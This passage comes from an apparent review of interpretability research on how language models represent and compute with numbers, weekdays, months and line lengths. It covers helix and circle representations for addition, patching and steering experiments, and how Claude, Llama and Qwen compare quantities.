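The reply identifies a separate problem in an experiment on facts. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of prompts, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum. The search can then succeed by finding a direction that copies the source prompt's answer, which is possible in any model that gives answers. It helps to test on new pairs, and to choose pairs for which patching the feature and copying the answer would give different results. If the base prompt asks for two days after Monday and the source prompt for three days after Thursday, patching the starting day should give Saturday, but copying the answer would give Sunday.

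Comparing with random subspaces doesn't solve either problem, because nobody has optimised them to change the answer. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, which uses such a comparison, acknowledges that the subspace illusion limits what it can show.

### Moving along a fitted curve

Patching jumps from one natural value to another. Steering along a path also tests the points between them, where flat and curved hypotheses disagree. For endpoints a and b, and t running from 0 to 1, the two paths are

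straight: (1 − t)a + tb

curved: s((1 − t)uₐ + tu_b),

where s is a function that turns a position u along the fitted curve into an activation.

If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of a straight line between two days k steps apart is cos(πk/7) from the centre. This distance is 0.90 for neighbouring days and 0.62 for days two steps apart, but only 0.22 for days three steps apart, which puts the midpoint far from any actual day. Only 29% of the straight line from Monday to Thursday lies at angles closest to Tuesday or Wednesday, compared with 67% of the arc.

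Wurgaft and colleagues compared the two paths in Llama 3.1 8B on questions whose answers were weekdays, months, letters or ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They recorded the last token's activation after layer 28 of 32, reduced it to 64 dimensions with PCA, and averaged the activations for each correct answer. They fitted cubic splines, which are smooth curves made of joined cubic pieces, exactly through these averages. The splines were closed loops for weekdays and months and open curves for letters and ages. They fitted a second set of curves through the model's average output probabilities for each answer.

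For up to 50 pairs of answers in each task, they moved the activation from one average to the other in 50 steps and recorded the output for 16 prompts. At each step, they measured how far the output probabilities p were from the nearest point q on the curve of natural outputs:

D = −ln Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

The sum inside the logarithm is the overlap between the two distributions. It is 1 if they are identical, which makes D zero. The table gives D summed over the 50 steps and the average overlap that total implies.

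| Task | Straight: total | Curved: total | Straight: overlap | Curved: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 98% | 99% |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 98% | 99% |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 87% | 95% |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 76% | 90% |

Curved steering reduced the total by a factor of 2.6 to 3.0. For weekdays and months, however, outputs also stayed close to natural ones along most of the straight path. An even mixture of Monday and Thursday has a D of 0.35 from pure Monday, so fewer than three steps of that size would account for the whole weekday total. This fits the sudden jumps between days that Wurgaft and colleagues describe. For letters and ages, straight steering produced unnatural outputs over much more of the path.

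Besides following different paths, the two methods replaced different parts of the activation. Straight steering replaced the entire activation, while curved steering replaced only the 64 PCA components and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation. This should make little difference for weekdays and letters, which have only 49 and 48 prompts. Their activations vary in fewer than 64 dimensions, so the components capture all the variation. The difference could matter for ages, which has 909 prompts, but the improvement there was no larger than in the other tasks.

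A more serious limitation is that some of the orderly behaviour follows from how the curve was built. Each day's average activation tends to produce that day as the answer, so a path through Tuesday and Wednesday will produce those answers on the way to Thursday. A spline through the days in alphabetical order would presumably produce them in that order. Straight segments between neighbouring days would also pass through the days in order, and on the circle they stay at least 0.90 of the radius from the centre. The comparison therefore shows that long straight lines are a poor way to steer, but not that the model uses the points of the curve between neighbouring days. Nor do the jumps show that the days lie on a circle, because a straight line from Monday to Thursday would also skip Tuesday and Wednesday if each day had a direction perpendicular to all the others.

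The reverse experiment described earlier, in which Wurgaft and colleagues searched for activations that produce a natural sequence of outputs, avoids some of these problems. They started the search from a straight line and measured how much of the resulting path's variation the fitted activation curve explained. For weekdays, months and letters, the R² was 0.75 to 0.78, against 0.23 to 0.42 for straight lines. The match was much looser for ages, with an R² of 0.47 against 0.24. The measure covers only the directions in which the fitted curve extends, so it would miss detours in other directions.

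Both experiments changed the answer itself, four layers before the output. Little computation remains at that depth, so we should expect the shapes of the activations and the output probabilities to agree somewhat. Wurgaft and colleagues leave steering intermediate quantities to future work. Gupta and colleagues found stepwise changes when they steered weekdays at an early layer, so the smooth pattern may not hold throughout the model.

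### Sufficiency, necessity and backup routes

If patching a subspace changes the answer as predicted, the subspace is sufficient to control the answer in that setting. If ablating it stops the model from producing the answer, it is necessary. Neither result implies the other. Suppose a model stores the same number twice and uses the larger copy. Raising one copy is enough to raise the output, but ablating one copy changes nothing because the model uses the other.

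Such backups occur in trained models. Sharma and colleagues trained four copies of a small transformer to match a verb to its subject. In three of them, blocking the attention link from the verb to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth copy also sent some of the information through the first layer, so accuracy collapsed only when the link was blocked in both layers. Blocking it in the second layer alone would have wrongly suggested that this copy didn't need attention from the verb to the subject. Researchers can detect a backup by ablating candidate routes together as well as separately, but only if they know which routes to include.

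A structure can also be necessary without being sufficient. When Sharma and colleagues kept only the probe directions in the queries and keys of their bracket models, attention to the right bracket got worse too. A subspace that controls most of the answer may not be the only part of the activation that carries information about the task. In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026), the learned subspace carried most of this information, but the rest of the activation still gave 39% accuracy, rising to 58% with more examples in the prompt.

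Feucht and colleagues tested whether 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.2% of the neurons in that feed-forward block, are necessary and sufficient for ordinary addition. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy from 95% to 24%. Setting all the block's other neurons to zero reduced it only to 86%, mostly through errors on sums of two large numbers. The 28 neurons are therefore necessary for most of these answers and, within that block, nearly sufficient.

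## Addition and the circles of numbers

The 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B add numbers that the model represents on several circles at once. Researchers call the coordinates on these circles Fourier features. For a period T, the number n has the coordinates

(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T)),

which is the formula that put the weekdays on a circle, with T = 7. Numbers that differ by a multiple of T share a point. A circle with T = 10 therefore records only the units digit, and one with T = 2 records only whether the number is even.

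### Adding by angle

To add two numbers on a circle, we add their angles. With T = 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 8 is at 288. Their sum is 504 degrees, which is one full turn plus 144 degrees, the position of 4. This is the right units digit for 14, but 4 and 14 have the same position on this circle, so the ten is lost. A circle with T = 100 keeps them apart because each unit is 3.6 degrees, and 21.6 + 28.8 = 50.4 degrees, the position of 14.

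The larger circle is too imprecise to make the smaller one unnecessary. Suppose the model scores each candidate answer c by the inner product of c's point and the point for the true sum s. This score equals cos(2π(s − c)/T). As *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, a cosine is nearly flat around its peak, so with a long period the neighbours of the right answer score almost as well. The table gives the scores for 6 + 8 if four circles count equally.

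| Candidate | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 13 or 15 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.998 | 1.12 |
| 4 or 24 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 114 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The large circle alone separates 14 from 15 by only 0.002, but adding the small circles widens the gap. Among numbers below 100, the hardest to distinguish from 14 are then 4 and 24. The four circles can't separate 14 from 114 at all, because every period divides 100. Separating them would take a circle with a longer period or a straight line along which numbers increase.

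*Close enough?* (2026) describes an early study by Zhou and colleagues of addition in a fine-tuned GPT-2-XL. The study found that feed-forward layers used long periods to approximate the size of the answer, while attention layers used short periods to compute the remainders.

Adding angles takes more than adding vectors. If attention copies both numbers to the last token and simply adds them, the points for 6 and 8 combine into a vector at 252 degrees, which is the position of 7, their average. The points for 1 and 6 are opposite each other and cancel out. To get the sum, the model needs products of the two numbers' coordinates, as in

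cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β,

or some way to double the average angle. Both require a nonlinear step, so the feed-forward blocks are the likeliest place for the addition.

### A helix in three models

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) makes the most detailed case that models add this way. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums a + b with a and b from 0 to 99. The models answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% correctly, respectively. Most of the analysis concerns GPT-J, which has simpler feed-forward blocks than Llama.

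"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" first recorded GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 360 after its first layer and measured how strongly the activations repeat at each period. The strongest short periods were 2, 5 and 10. For the numbers 0 to 99, the first principal component also increased almost linearly with the number.

Peaks like these are weak evidence of a useful representation. *Convergent Evolution* finds the same periods in how often each number token appears in training text, with no model involved. In an LSTM, an older type of network, the signal at period 10 was stronger than in a transformer trained on the same text, but a linear probe could not pick it out because numbers with the same units digit differed too much in other ways. GPT-J's peak at period 2 disappeared when Kantamneni and Tegmark analysed 361 numbers instead of 360.

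They therefore fitted an explicit shape and tested it by intervention. The shape is

h(n) = C · (n, cos(2πn/T₁), sin(2πn/T₁), …, cos(2πn/T₄), sin(2πn/T₄)),

with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. They included 100 because its signal was large and because we write numbers in base 10. Linear regression gives the matrix C, which places each function's contribution in activation space. With a single period, the curve would be an ordinary helix like the one in the ten-digit example. With four, it climbs along one straight axis while turning in four planes. Its intrinsic dimension is 1. It has nine functions, but sin(πn) is zero for every whole number, so the numbers themselves span at most eight dimensions.

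To intervene, they ran GPT-J on a problem with a different first number, such as 50 + 8 instead of 6 + 8, and replaced the activation at that number with the point the fitted helix assigns to 6. They then measured how much the model's score for 14 rose. The table compares the helix with four alternatives, each at its most effective layer: the real activation for the right number, the same fit without the straight axis, the first nine principal components of the real activation, and a polynomial with nine terms.

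| Task | Real activation | Helix | Circles only | Nine components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

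For addition, the helix has 86% of the effect of the real activation, compared with 73% for nine principal components, so the directions that matter for addition are not simply those with the most variance. The polynomial has as many terms as the helix but only 37% of the effect, because a smooth curve of the kind that produces horseshoes can't alternate between even and odd numbers. The helix's straight axis adds little to the effect of its circles.

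Principal components did better than the helix on division, multiplication and the equation, so GPT-J's number representations probably contain structure that the helix does not capture. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* has since found that ribbons and tori fit better than a plain helix, which refines the helix account.

Several controls make overfitting an unlikely explanation for the addition result. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix on 80% of the numbers and patched with the other 20%, the helix still beat principal components. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no useful effect. Removing the helix's dimensions from the activation hurt performance about as much as removing the whole activation, so the model also depends on something in this subspace.

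### From two helices to one

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds by rotation, using what earlier work on small transformers called the "Clock" algorithm:

1. The model places a and b on helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. Feed-forward blocks 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b.
4. Feed-forward blocks 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

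The evidence for the second step is that 20 of the 448 attention heads account for 84% of the heads' combined effect, and that eleven of these 20 mainly carry the helices for a and b. The evidence for the third is that a helix fitted to the sum can replace the last token's activation. At some layers, this nine-function helix worked better than 27 principal components. As expected, blocks up to layer 18 affect the answer mostly through later blocks, while those from layer 19 on increasingly affect it directly.

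GPT-J's mistakes are consistent with it representing numbers on circles. Its wrong numerical answers are exactly 10 too low in 46% of cases and exactly 10 too high in 28%, and these two answers score closest to the correct one in the table above. Answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common when the units digits added up to more than ten, so Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect the final readout rather than forgotten carries.

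They also asked why a model would use circles when adding along a line is much simpler. A straight line fitted to GPT-J's activations for 0 to 99 had an R² of 0.997, but adding positions along it gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100, compared with over 80% for GPT-J itself. Over this range, an R² of 0.997 leaves a typical error of about 1.6, which is larger than the gap between neighbouring numbers.

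Nobody has shown how the feed-forward blocks turn the helices for the two addends into the helix for the sum, which is the central step in this account. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the blocks use trigonometric identities like the one above, but couldn't isolate that computation. The helix for the sum also had a weaker effect in Llama than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama may use additional methods, perhaps because its feed-forward blocks multiply pairs of readings.

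### A bag of narrow rules

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier work on arithmetic into studies that found algorithms and studies that found heuristics. The main evidence for heuristics comes from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), in which Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models on all four basic operations. They found that about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late feed-forward blocks of the 8-billion-parameter Llama, or 1.5% of the total, are enough for most of the model's arithmetic.

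Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One fires on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it therefore raises the score of 158 and of about thirty wrong answers. Other neurons respond when an operand is even, when a result has a certain last digit, or when both operands are equal. Each raises the right answer's score slightly, and that answer ends up with the highest score because more neurons raise its score than any other number's.

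Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such rule. That figure depends on a lenient criterion, since a neuron could match any of a long list of rules and needed only a 60% overlap with the inputs the rule predicts. The ablations are better evidence. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 points on problems the rule applies to, and by less on other problems. Switching off neurons from several rules that apply to a given problem lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number from rules that don't.

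Much of this is compatible with the helix, because the helix describes the activations that pass between layers, while the rules describe single neurons that read them. Suppose a neuron reads the T = 10 circle along the direction of 4. Its input is 1 for sums ending in 4, 0.81 for sums ending in 3 or 5, and lower for the rest. If the neuron fires only when its input is above 0.9, it follows the rule "the result ends in 4". A neuron that reads the T = 100 circle along the direction of 50, with a threshold of 0.6, fires for sums from 36 to 64 and for no others below 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons rise and fall with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100.

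Not all of the rules reduce to these circles, though. A neuron that fires when both operands are equal depends on their difference, which a helix for the sum doesn't encode. The list of rules also includes remainders after division by numbers such as 7 and 13, although it covers multiplication and division as well as addition. Nikankin and colleagues consider Fourier features to be only part of the mechanism.

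The remaining disagreement is over whether the neurons together perform a rotation or follow unrelated rules. If they perform a rotation, the combined output of the neurons for one period should be a vector at the angle of the sum, whatever the two numbers are. There is no reason to expect that pattern if the rules are unrelated. Testing this requires examining the combined output of a whole group of neurons.

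### Six months after August

Feucht and colleagues compared how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months, weekdays and hours with how it does ordinary addition. They found that, when asked for the month six months after August, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents months on a circle, where rotating by half a turn would give the answer.

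The model's errors suggest that it doesn't add months by rotating around a circle. If it did, "four months after November" would be no harder than "four months after January". But Llama answered 100% of questions correctly when the count didn't go past December, 68% when it went past once, and 31% when it went past twice. Larger offsets may be harder for other reasons, so this pattern alone doesn't rule out rotation.

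The patching experiments are much stronger evidence. Feucht and colleagues had already used alignment search to find the subspace at the last token that holds the answer to each task. They then patched between pairs of tasks, within the combined subspace of the two. Patching from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months should produce February if the model holds 14 at that point in both cases. At layer 18, such patches produced the predicted month about as often as the model answers ordinary month questions correctly. For weekdays and hours, they produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time.

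Patching in the other direction, from a month question into an addition problem, reveals the sum itself. Patching from "six months after August" tended to make the model answer 14. Across all month questions, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and it never answered with a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but they produced different numbers after patching. They would share a position on a twelve-month circle, so the patched subspace must contain more than that position. Even for questions that the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the patch revealed the correct sum in 63% of cases, which shows that in those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

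Circles whose periods all divide 100 would explain the answers that were too large by 100, because 14 and 114 fall at the same point on each of these circles. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the patch doesn't supply a hundreds digit because the model never needs one when it works with months.

To find the circles, they trained linear probes on addition problems to predict the cosine and sine of the sum for every period up to 150. The clearest periods were 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. They then applied the same probes, without retraining, to the other three tasks. The activations in those tasks formed circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10, although months repeat every 12, weekdays every 7 and hours every 24.

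They also steered along these probes. For "four months after March", they moved the activation's position on each circle from the angle for 7 to the angle for 6, which should change the answer from July to June. On average, steering produced the intended answers in all four tasks, but only after they enlarged the circles to ten times their original size. Even then, it worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January".

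A factor of ten takes an activation far outside its normal range, so this experiment shows that the circles can control the answer, but not that they do so at their normal size. Feucht and colleagues infer that changing these features at layer 18 may not fully override the later computation. They may also have needed such a large factor because they steered along the probes' weights, which may not be the best directions for changing a feature. The patches avoid the problem of scale because they use values the model itself produced.

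Feucht and colleagues selected 28 neurons in layer 18 that write strongly into the answer subspace for addition. These neurons connect the circles to the model's weights. They include nearly all the neurons that met the same criterion for months, weekdays or hours. The table gives the model's accuracy for offsets of up to one full cycle.

| Task | Normal | The 28 set to zero | All others in the block set to zero | Signs of the 28 reversed | Guessing |
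|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 20% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 15% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 16% | 4% |

The neurons fall into groups, one for each of the six periods. Those in the period-5 group, for example, fire in a pattern that repeats every five numbers and write into the plane of the period-5 circle. Only two neurons have a period of 2. When Feucht and colleagues switched off just those two, probability moved from the right answer to its immediate neighbours, as expected from the scoring table for 6 + 8.

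These groups largely reconcile the algorithm with the rules. In Llama, each feed-forward neuron multiplies two readings of the activation. In one period-5 neuron, the first reading responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the second when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 after division by five. On its own, this neuron follows a narrow rule of the kind Nikankin and colleagues describe. But the group's outputs add up to a vector that points roughly at the sum's position on the period-5 circle. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one reading responds to the starting hour and the other to the offset, which would suit the products in the trigonometric identity. This evidence comes from one layer of one model and doesn't show that every arithmetic rule belongs to such a group.

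Weekdays fit the account least well. Patching them into addition problems produced sums that were four too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. But steering worked best with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand how the model numbers the days, though the ablations show that it uses the same neurons.

The months example shows that the geometry of a concept's representation need not match the geometry of the computation. A researcher who found only the twelve-month circle would have predicted the wrong algorithm. The circle may still supply the input, as with weekdays. How the model converts 14 to February remains unknown.

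The computation in between still uses low-dimensional structure. The answer subspace for months has eight of the 4,096 dimensions, and within it the sum lies on circles that each fit in a plane. Each group of neurons writes to its own circle, in directions perpendicular to the other groups', so the layer seems to treat the circles as separate two-dimensional features more than as a single winding curve. That favours the flat-subspace hypothesis for this step. To find such structure, researchers have to probe for the intermediate quantities an algorithm would compute, such as a sum of 14 that appears in neither the question nor the answer.

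## Counting and comparing numbers

Circles suit a quantity that repeats, such as a units digit. Two detailed studies reached opposite conclusions about whether models also need curves for quantities that only increase. Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks line length by rotating one curve to line up with another. Hindupur and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct compares two numbers along straight directions, although it represents the numbers on a curve.

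### Finding the end of a line

Much of the text models train on has a fixed maximum line width. To predict a line break, a model has to count the characters since the last break, infer the width from earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits in the space left. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, the limit is 50 characters and the line so far has 42. Adding "tin" brings it to 46, which fits, but "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should break the line.

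They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged Claude's activations after layer 2 for each character count. These 150 averages form the twisting curve described earlier, and six components capture 95% of its variance. A dictionary similar to an SAE's divided the curve among ten features. Each feature fires over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and the ranges get wider as the count rises.

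The curve ripples because the counts have to share so few dimensions, and the ripples help to keep neighbouring counts apart. Suppose all 150 points must stay within a distance of 1 from zero. On a straight line, neighbours can be at most 0.013 apart. Spread once around a circle, they are 0.042 apart. A second circle that the points go around five times gives

(cos θ, sin θ, cos 5θ, sin 5θ)/√2, with θ = 2πn/150,

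and neighbours are now 0.151 apart, eleven times as far as on the line. The price is that some distant counts look alike. In this example, the cosine similarity is −0.10 for counts 15 apart but 0.65 for counts 30 apart. Claude's curve shows a much fainter version of this pattern, which Gurnee and colleagues call ringing.

The extra dimensions may not make the count easier to read. Probes with a separate output for each of the 150 counts had a typical error of 5 characters. The linear probe, with an R² of 0.985, would have about the same error if the counts were spread evenly.

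### Comparing by rotation

The stronger case for curvature comes from how Claude compares the count with the line width. An attention head decides how much to attend to an earlier token by applying linear maps to the two activations and taking an inner product. In certain heads, these maps turn the curves so that a count of i lines up with a width slightly larger than i. If the offset is 5 characters, the score on the example curve for a count i and a width k is

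½ cos(2π(k − i − 5)/150) + ½ cos(10π(k − i − 5)/150).

For a width of 50, the score peaks at 1 when the count is 45 and drops to 0.74 when the count is 40. With only the slow circle, the score would still be 0.98 at a count of 40, too close to the peak to be very useful.

Claude has several such heads with different offsets, so each responds most strongly at a different distance from the end of the line. A single head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the heads' combined output differs between the two. A plane captures 92% of the variance in the representation of characters remaining.

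A model could detect the end of a line of text without representing the count and the width on curves. A straight line that misses zero also supplies a constant, which would let a head compute i − k, the count minus the width, and this difference rises steadily towards the end of the text line. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a one-dimensional representation couldn't support this comparison, because a head could only multiply the count by the width, and the product has no natural threshold. Their argument is true of a ray starting at zero. The evidence that Claude does use curves is that its weights align the two at an offset and its heads respond in peaks.

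The final decision about whether to break the line uses much straighter geometry. Near the end of the model, the representations of the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular subspaces, with only moderate curvature. When the two vectors are added, a plane separates the words that fit from those that don't. On real text, this plane predicted line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91.

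Interventions confirm that Claude uses the count. Setting the count subspace to zero in an early layer had a large effect on predictions only where the next token was a line break. In the "aluminum" example, Gurnee and colleagues changed whether Claude broke the line by replacing the average activation for the true count with the average for another count, within the six dimensions only. They didn't run the same test on a single direction for comparison. Both the old and new averages lie on the curve, so the experiment doesn't show whether the curve's bends matter.

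They also used their account of the counting heads to design a test. In some records of code changes, the characters "@@" mark a place where counting should restart, and heads that normally attend to the previous line break attend to this marker instead. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt drew these heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction of a new one, which had a probability of 0.79 without the insertion. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, and most of the few very disruptive ones come from code.

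### The count in open models

In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the same curve in models with public weights, using lines of up to 150 characters. The table gives the share of line breaks each model predicted, the R² of a linear probe for the count at its best layer, and the variance of the average activations in the first three components.

| Model | Line breaks predicted | Probe R² | First three components |
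|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 0.87 | 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0.85 | 95% |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 0.72 | 97% |
| Pythia-160m | 36% | 0.74 | 95% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20%, depending on size | 0.36 | 79% |

The curve therefore isn't unique to Claude, though in most of these models it needs about three dimensions instead of six. The probes also worked best in later layers than they did in Claude, and never in the first two. Probes recover the count about equally well from the two Pythia models, but the larger one predicts far more line breaks, so a readable count doesn't guarantee that a model predicts line breaks well. Sinii and Balagansky didn't run interventions, so their results don't show which models use the curve.

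In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) intervened in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the curve's three main components at layer 5 made line breaks much less accurate, while removing three random dimensions had almost no effect. They then trained the model to place its counts on an ideal helix at that layer, without giving it the correct line-break positions. This reduced the average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3.

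One of the helix's three coordinates is simply the count, so this result doesn't show that the model needs the curvature. Copying the improved helix coordinates into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9, so most of the benefit came from changes elsewhere in the activation. Ordinary training on line breaks reduced the error further, to 4.6, while barely improving the fit to the helix (from an R² of 0.69 to 0.73).

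### Which of two numbers is larger

Hindupur and colleagues showed Qwen one solved example, then had it complete a sentence naming the larger of two two-digit numbers, y1 and y2. Qwen answered correctly for all 8,010 ordered pairs of different numbers. They describe its method in five steps:

1. By layer 13, the model has encoded the size of each number along one direction at that number's own token.
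2. In layer 14, an attention head copies the size of the first number to the second number's token and writes it along a new direction, v₁.
3. The residual stream adds this to the second number's size, which lies along v₂. The sum is v₁f₁(y1) + v₂f₂(y2), a point in a plane, where f₁ and f₂ rise with the numbers but not at a constant rate.
4. Six neurons in layer 14's feed-forward block respond to particular regions of the plane. Some compare the numbers within a limited range, and others only detect the range.
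5. Six neurons in layer 15's block combine these local results into a comparison that works over the whole range. Their output sets a single direction that records which number is larger.

The directions v₁ and v₂ are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.08, so the two sizes hardly interfere with each other. A straight line in the plane separates pairs whose first number is larger from the rest. Claude uses the same arrangement to decide whether a word fits.

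To answer with the larger of two numbers, Qwen identifies which position holds it and copies the number written there. The patching experiments rely on this behavior. If the prompt asks for the maximum of 12 and 61, and a patch replaces the represented size of 12 with that of 99, Qwen answers 12. The table gives the share of held-out pairs that produce such an answer, scored by the answer's first digit.

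| What they replaced | First number changed | Second number changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation at the first number, layer 13 | 7% | – |
| One direction at the first number, layer 13 | 94% | – |
| Whole activation at the second number, layer 13 | 0% | 98% |
| v₂ alone, layer 13 | 0% | 79% |
| Plane of v₁ and v₂, layer 14 | 81% | 95% |
| Whole activation at the second number, layer 14 | 83% | 99% |

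These patches change the part of a number's activation that encodes its size and leave the rest unchanged. They should fail if the comparison requires activations to stay on the curve, but they usually succeed.

The 94% is less convincing than it looks, because replacing the whole activation at the same place worked only 7% of the time. The same kind of gap was the warning sign in Makelov and colleagues' experiment on GPT-2. Hindupur and colleagues found this direction with distributed alignment search, which they acknowledge can exploit shortcuts. With 16 training pairs, the search overfitted, scoring 100% on those pairs and 69% on new ones, so they used 128.

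The results are stronger at the second number, where the plane has almost the same effect as the whole activation and v₂ is an ordinary principal component that nobody optimised to change the answer. The 12 neurons provide further support, because patching the plane had much less effect when Hindupur and colleagues held them at their original values, even though the two blocks contain 37,888 neurons.

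With three numbers, the model seems to repeat the comparison at each number after the first, recording whether that number is the largest so far. For 40, 70 and 55, it records "yes" at 70 and "no" at 55. An attention head in layer 20 then gathers these records at the final token. Hindupur and colleagues suspect that this step finds the most recent "yes", but they leave the details open. The evidence is also weaker here, because most patches shifted the scores of the possible answers without changing the answer.

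The main limitation is that the experiments mostly show sufficiency. Hindupur and colleagues don't claim that removing these directions would stop the model from comparing numbers. They also restrict their conclusion to ordered quantities that don't repeat in a cycle.

In a follow-up, Hindupur and colleagues trained a small attention model on numbers from 1 to 1,000 to track the largest number so far. They split each number's vector into its position along the first principal component and the remainder, then tested both parts. If 300 is given the position of 700, the model should keep answering 300 even after 500 appears. Giving 300 the remainder of 700 instead should make the model answer 700, then switch to 500 when 500 appears.

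Swapping the position prolonged the selection in 40% of cases and changed the number's identity in under 1%. Swapping the remainder changed the identity in 92% and the selection in under 3%. The two parts therefore have different functions, although the 40% shows that the separation is imperfect, especially for numbers close together. A linear probe predicted the number with an R² of 0.98, but its weights had a cosine of only 0.22 with the direction that controls selection, so the probe would have missed that direction.

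### Birth years, brackets and indentation

*The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2024) gives earlier evidence that models compare numbers along a straight line. It tested Llama 3 8B on birth years, death years and latitudes, with questions such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?". Five directions found by partial least squares predicted each quantity with an R² above 0.8. Pushing the second name's activation along the first of these directions changed more answers than pushing it along a random direction.

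The effect was clear for birth and death years but weak for latitude. The model answered only 56% of latitude comparisons correctly, so it may have been making little use of latitude even without the push. The test also counted any changed answer as a success, whether or not the push implied that change. The results show that the direction influences these answers, but they are weaker evidence of a comparison mechanism than the results from Qwen.

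Bassi and Tomar give reasons for caution about the curves. Their clearest one-dimensional structure was for bracket depth, the number of brackets still open. One component accounted for over 90% of the variance between the averages for different depths. But a probe for depth was at least 99% accurate on its training examples and only 53–57% accurate on new ones, where chance is about 9%. They attribute the gap to shortcuts based on which bracket appears.

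It is also doubtful that the averages form a scale from 0 to 10. In Gemma-2-2B, the averages for depths 2 to 10 point in nearly the same direction, and depth 0 stands apart. A tight cluster and one distant point would put nearly all the variance in one component even without such a scale.

Indentation is a better case, with held-out probe accuracy of about 94% in all three models. Replacing its three main directions with those from a different indentation level lowered probe accuracy by 49 to 67 percentage points, while replacing random directions had almost no effect. This shows where the probe finds the information, but not whether the model uses that information to write code.

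### Why the answers differ

The most likely explanation is that the two tasks need different operations. To find the larger of two numbers, a model needs a score that keeps rising as a number grows, which a straight direction provides. Claude's attention heads respond when two quantities are a particular distance apart, so they need a score that rises and then falls. An attention score can follow that pattern along a curve but not along a straight line. Feed-forward neurons can produce the same pattern from straight directions, as Qwen's do when they detect a limited range.

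Two results are consistent with this explanation. Claude uses a nearly straight arrangement to decide whether a word fits, which requires judging which quantity is larger. When Hindupur and colleagues gave their small model attention based on distances instead of inner products, the dominant direction for order disappeared.

The precision each task requires could also explain the difference. Claude has to distinguish counts a few characters apart, whereas the patching experiments in Qwen used two-digit numbers at least 10 apart. Qwen can distinguish 57 from 58, but nobody has shown that it uses a single direction to do so.

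Neither character counts nor the numbers in a comparison repeat in a cycle, so periodicity can't explain this disagreement. It may matter for months. Todd and colleagues found that training Llama's representations towards circles raised accuracy from 36% to 73%, while training them towards evenly spaced lines raised it to 61%. But the circles fixed 14 coordinates and the lines only two. Two coordinates that recorded only whether each number was odd or even gave 63% accuracy, so much of the circles' advantage may come from having more coordinates.

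The models and methods also differ. Bassi and Tomar found that attention heads rearranged the indentation averages far more in Qwen3-4B than in either Gemma model, so architecture or training could matter. Gurnee and colleagues patched six dimensions at once, so their experiment can't rule out that one dimension would have been enough. Hindupur and colleagues can't show that the model ignores the rest of the curve, because they looked for single directions.

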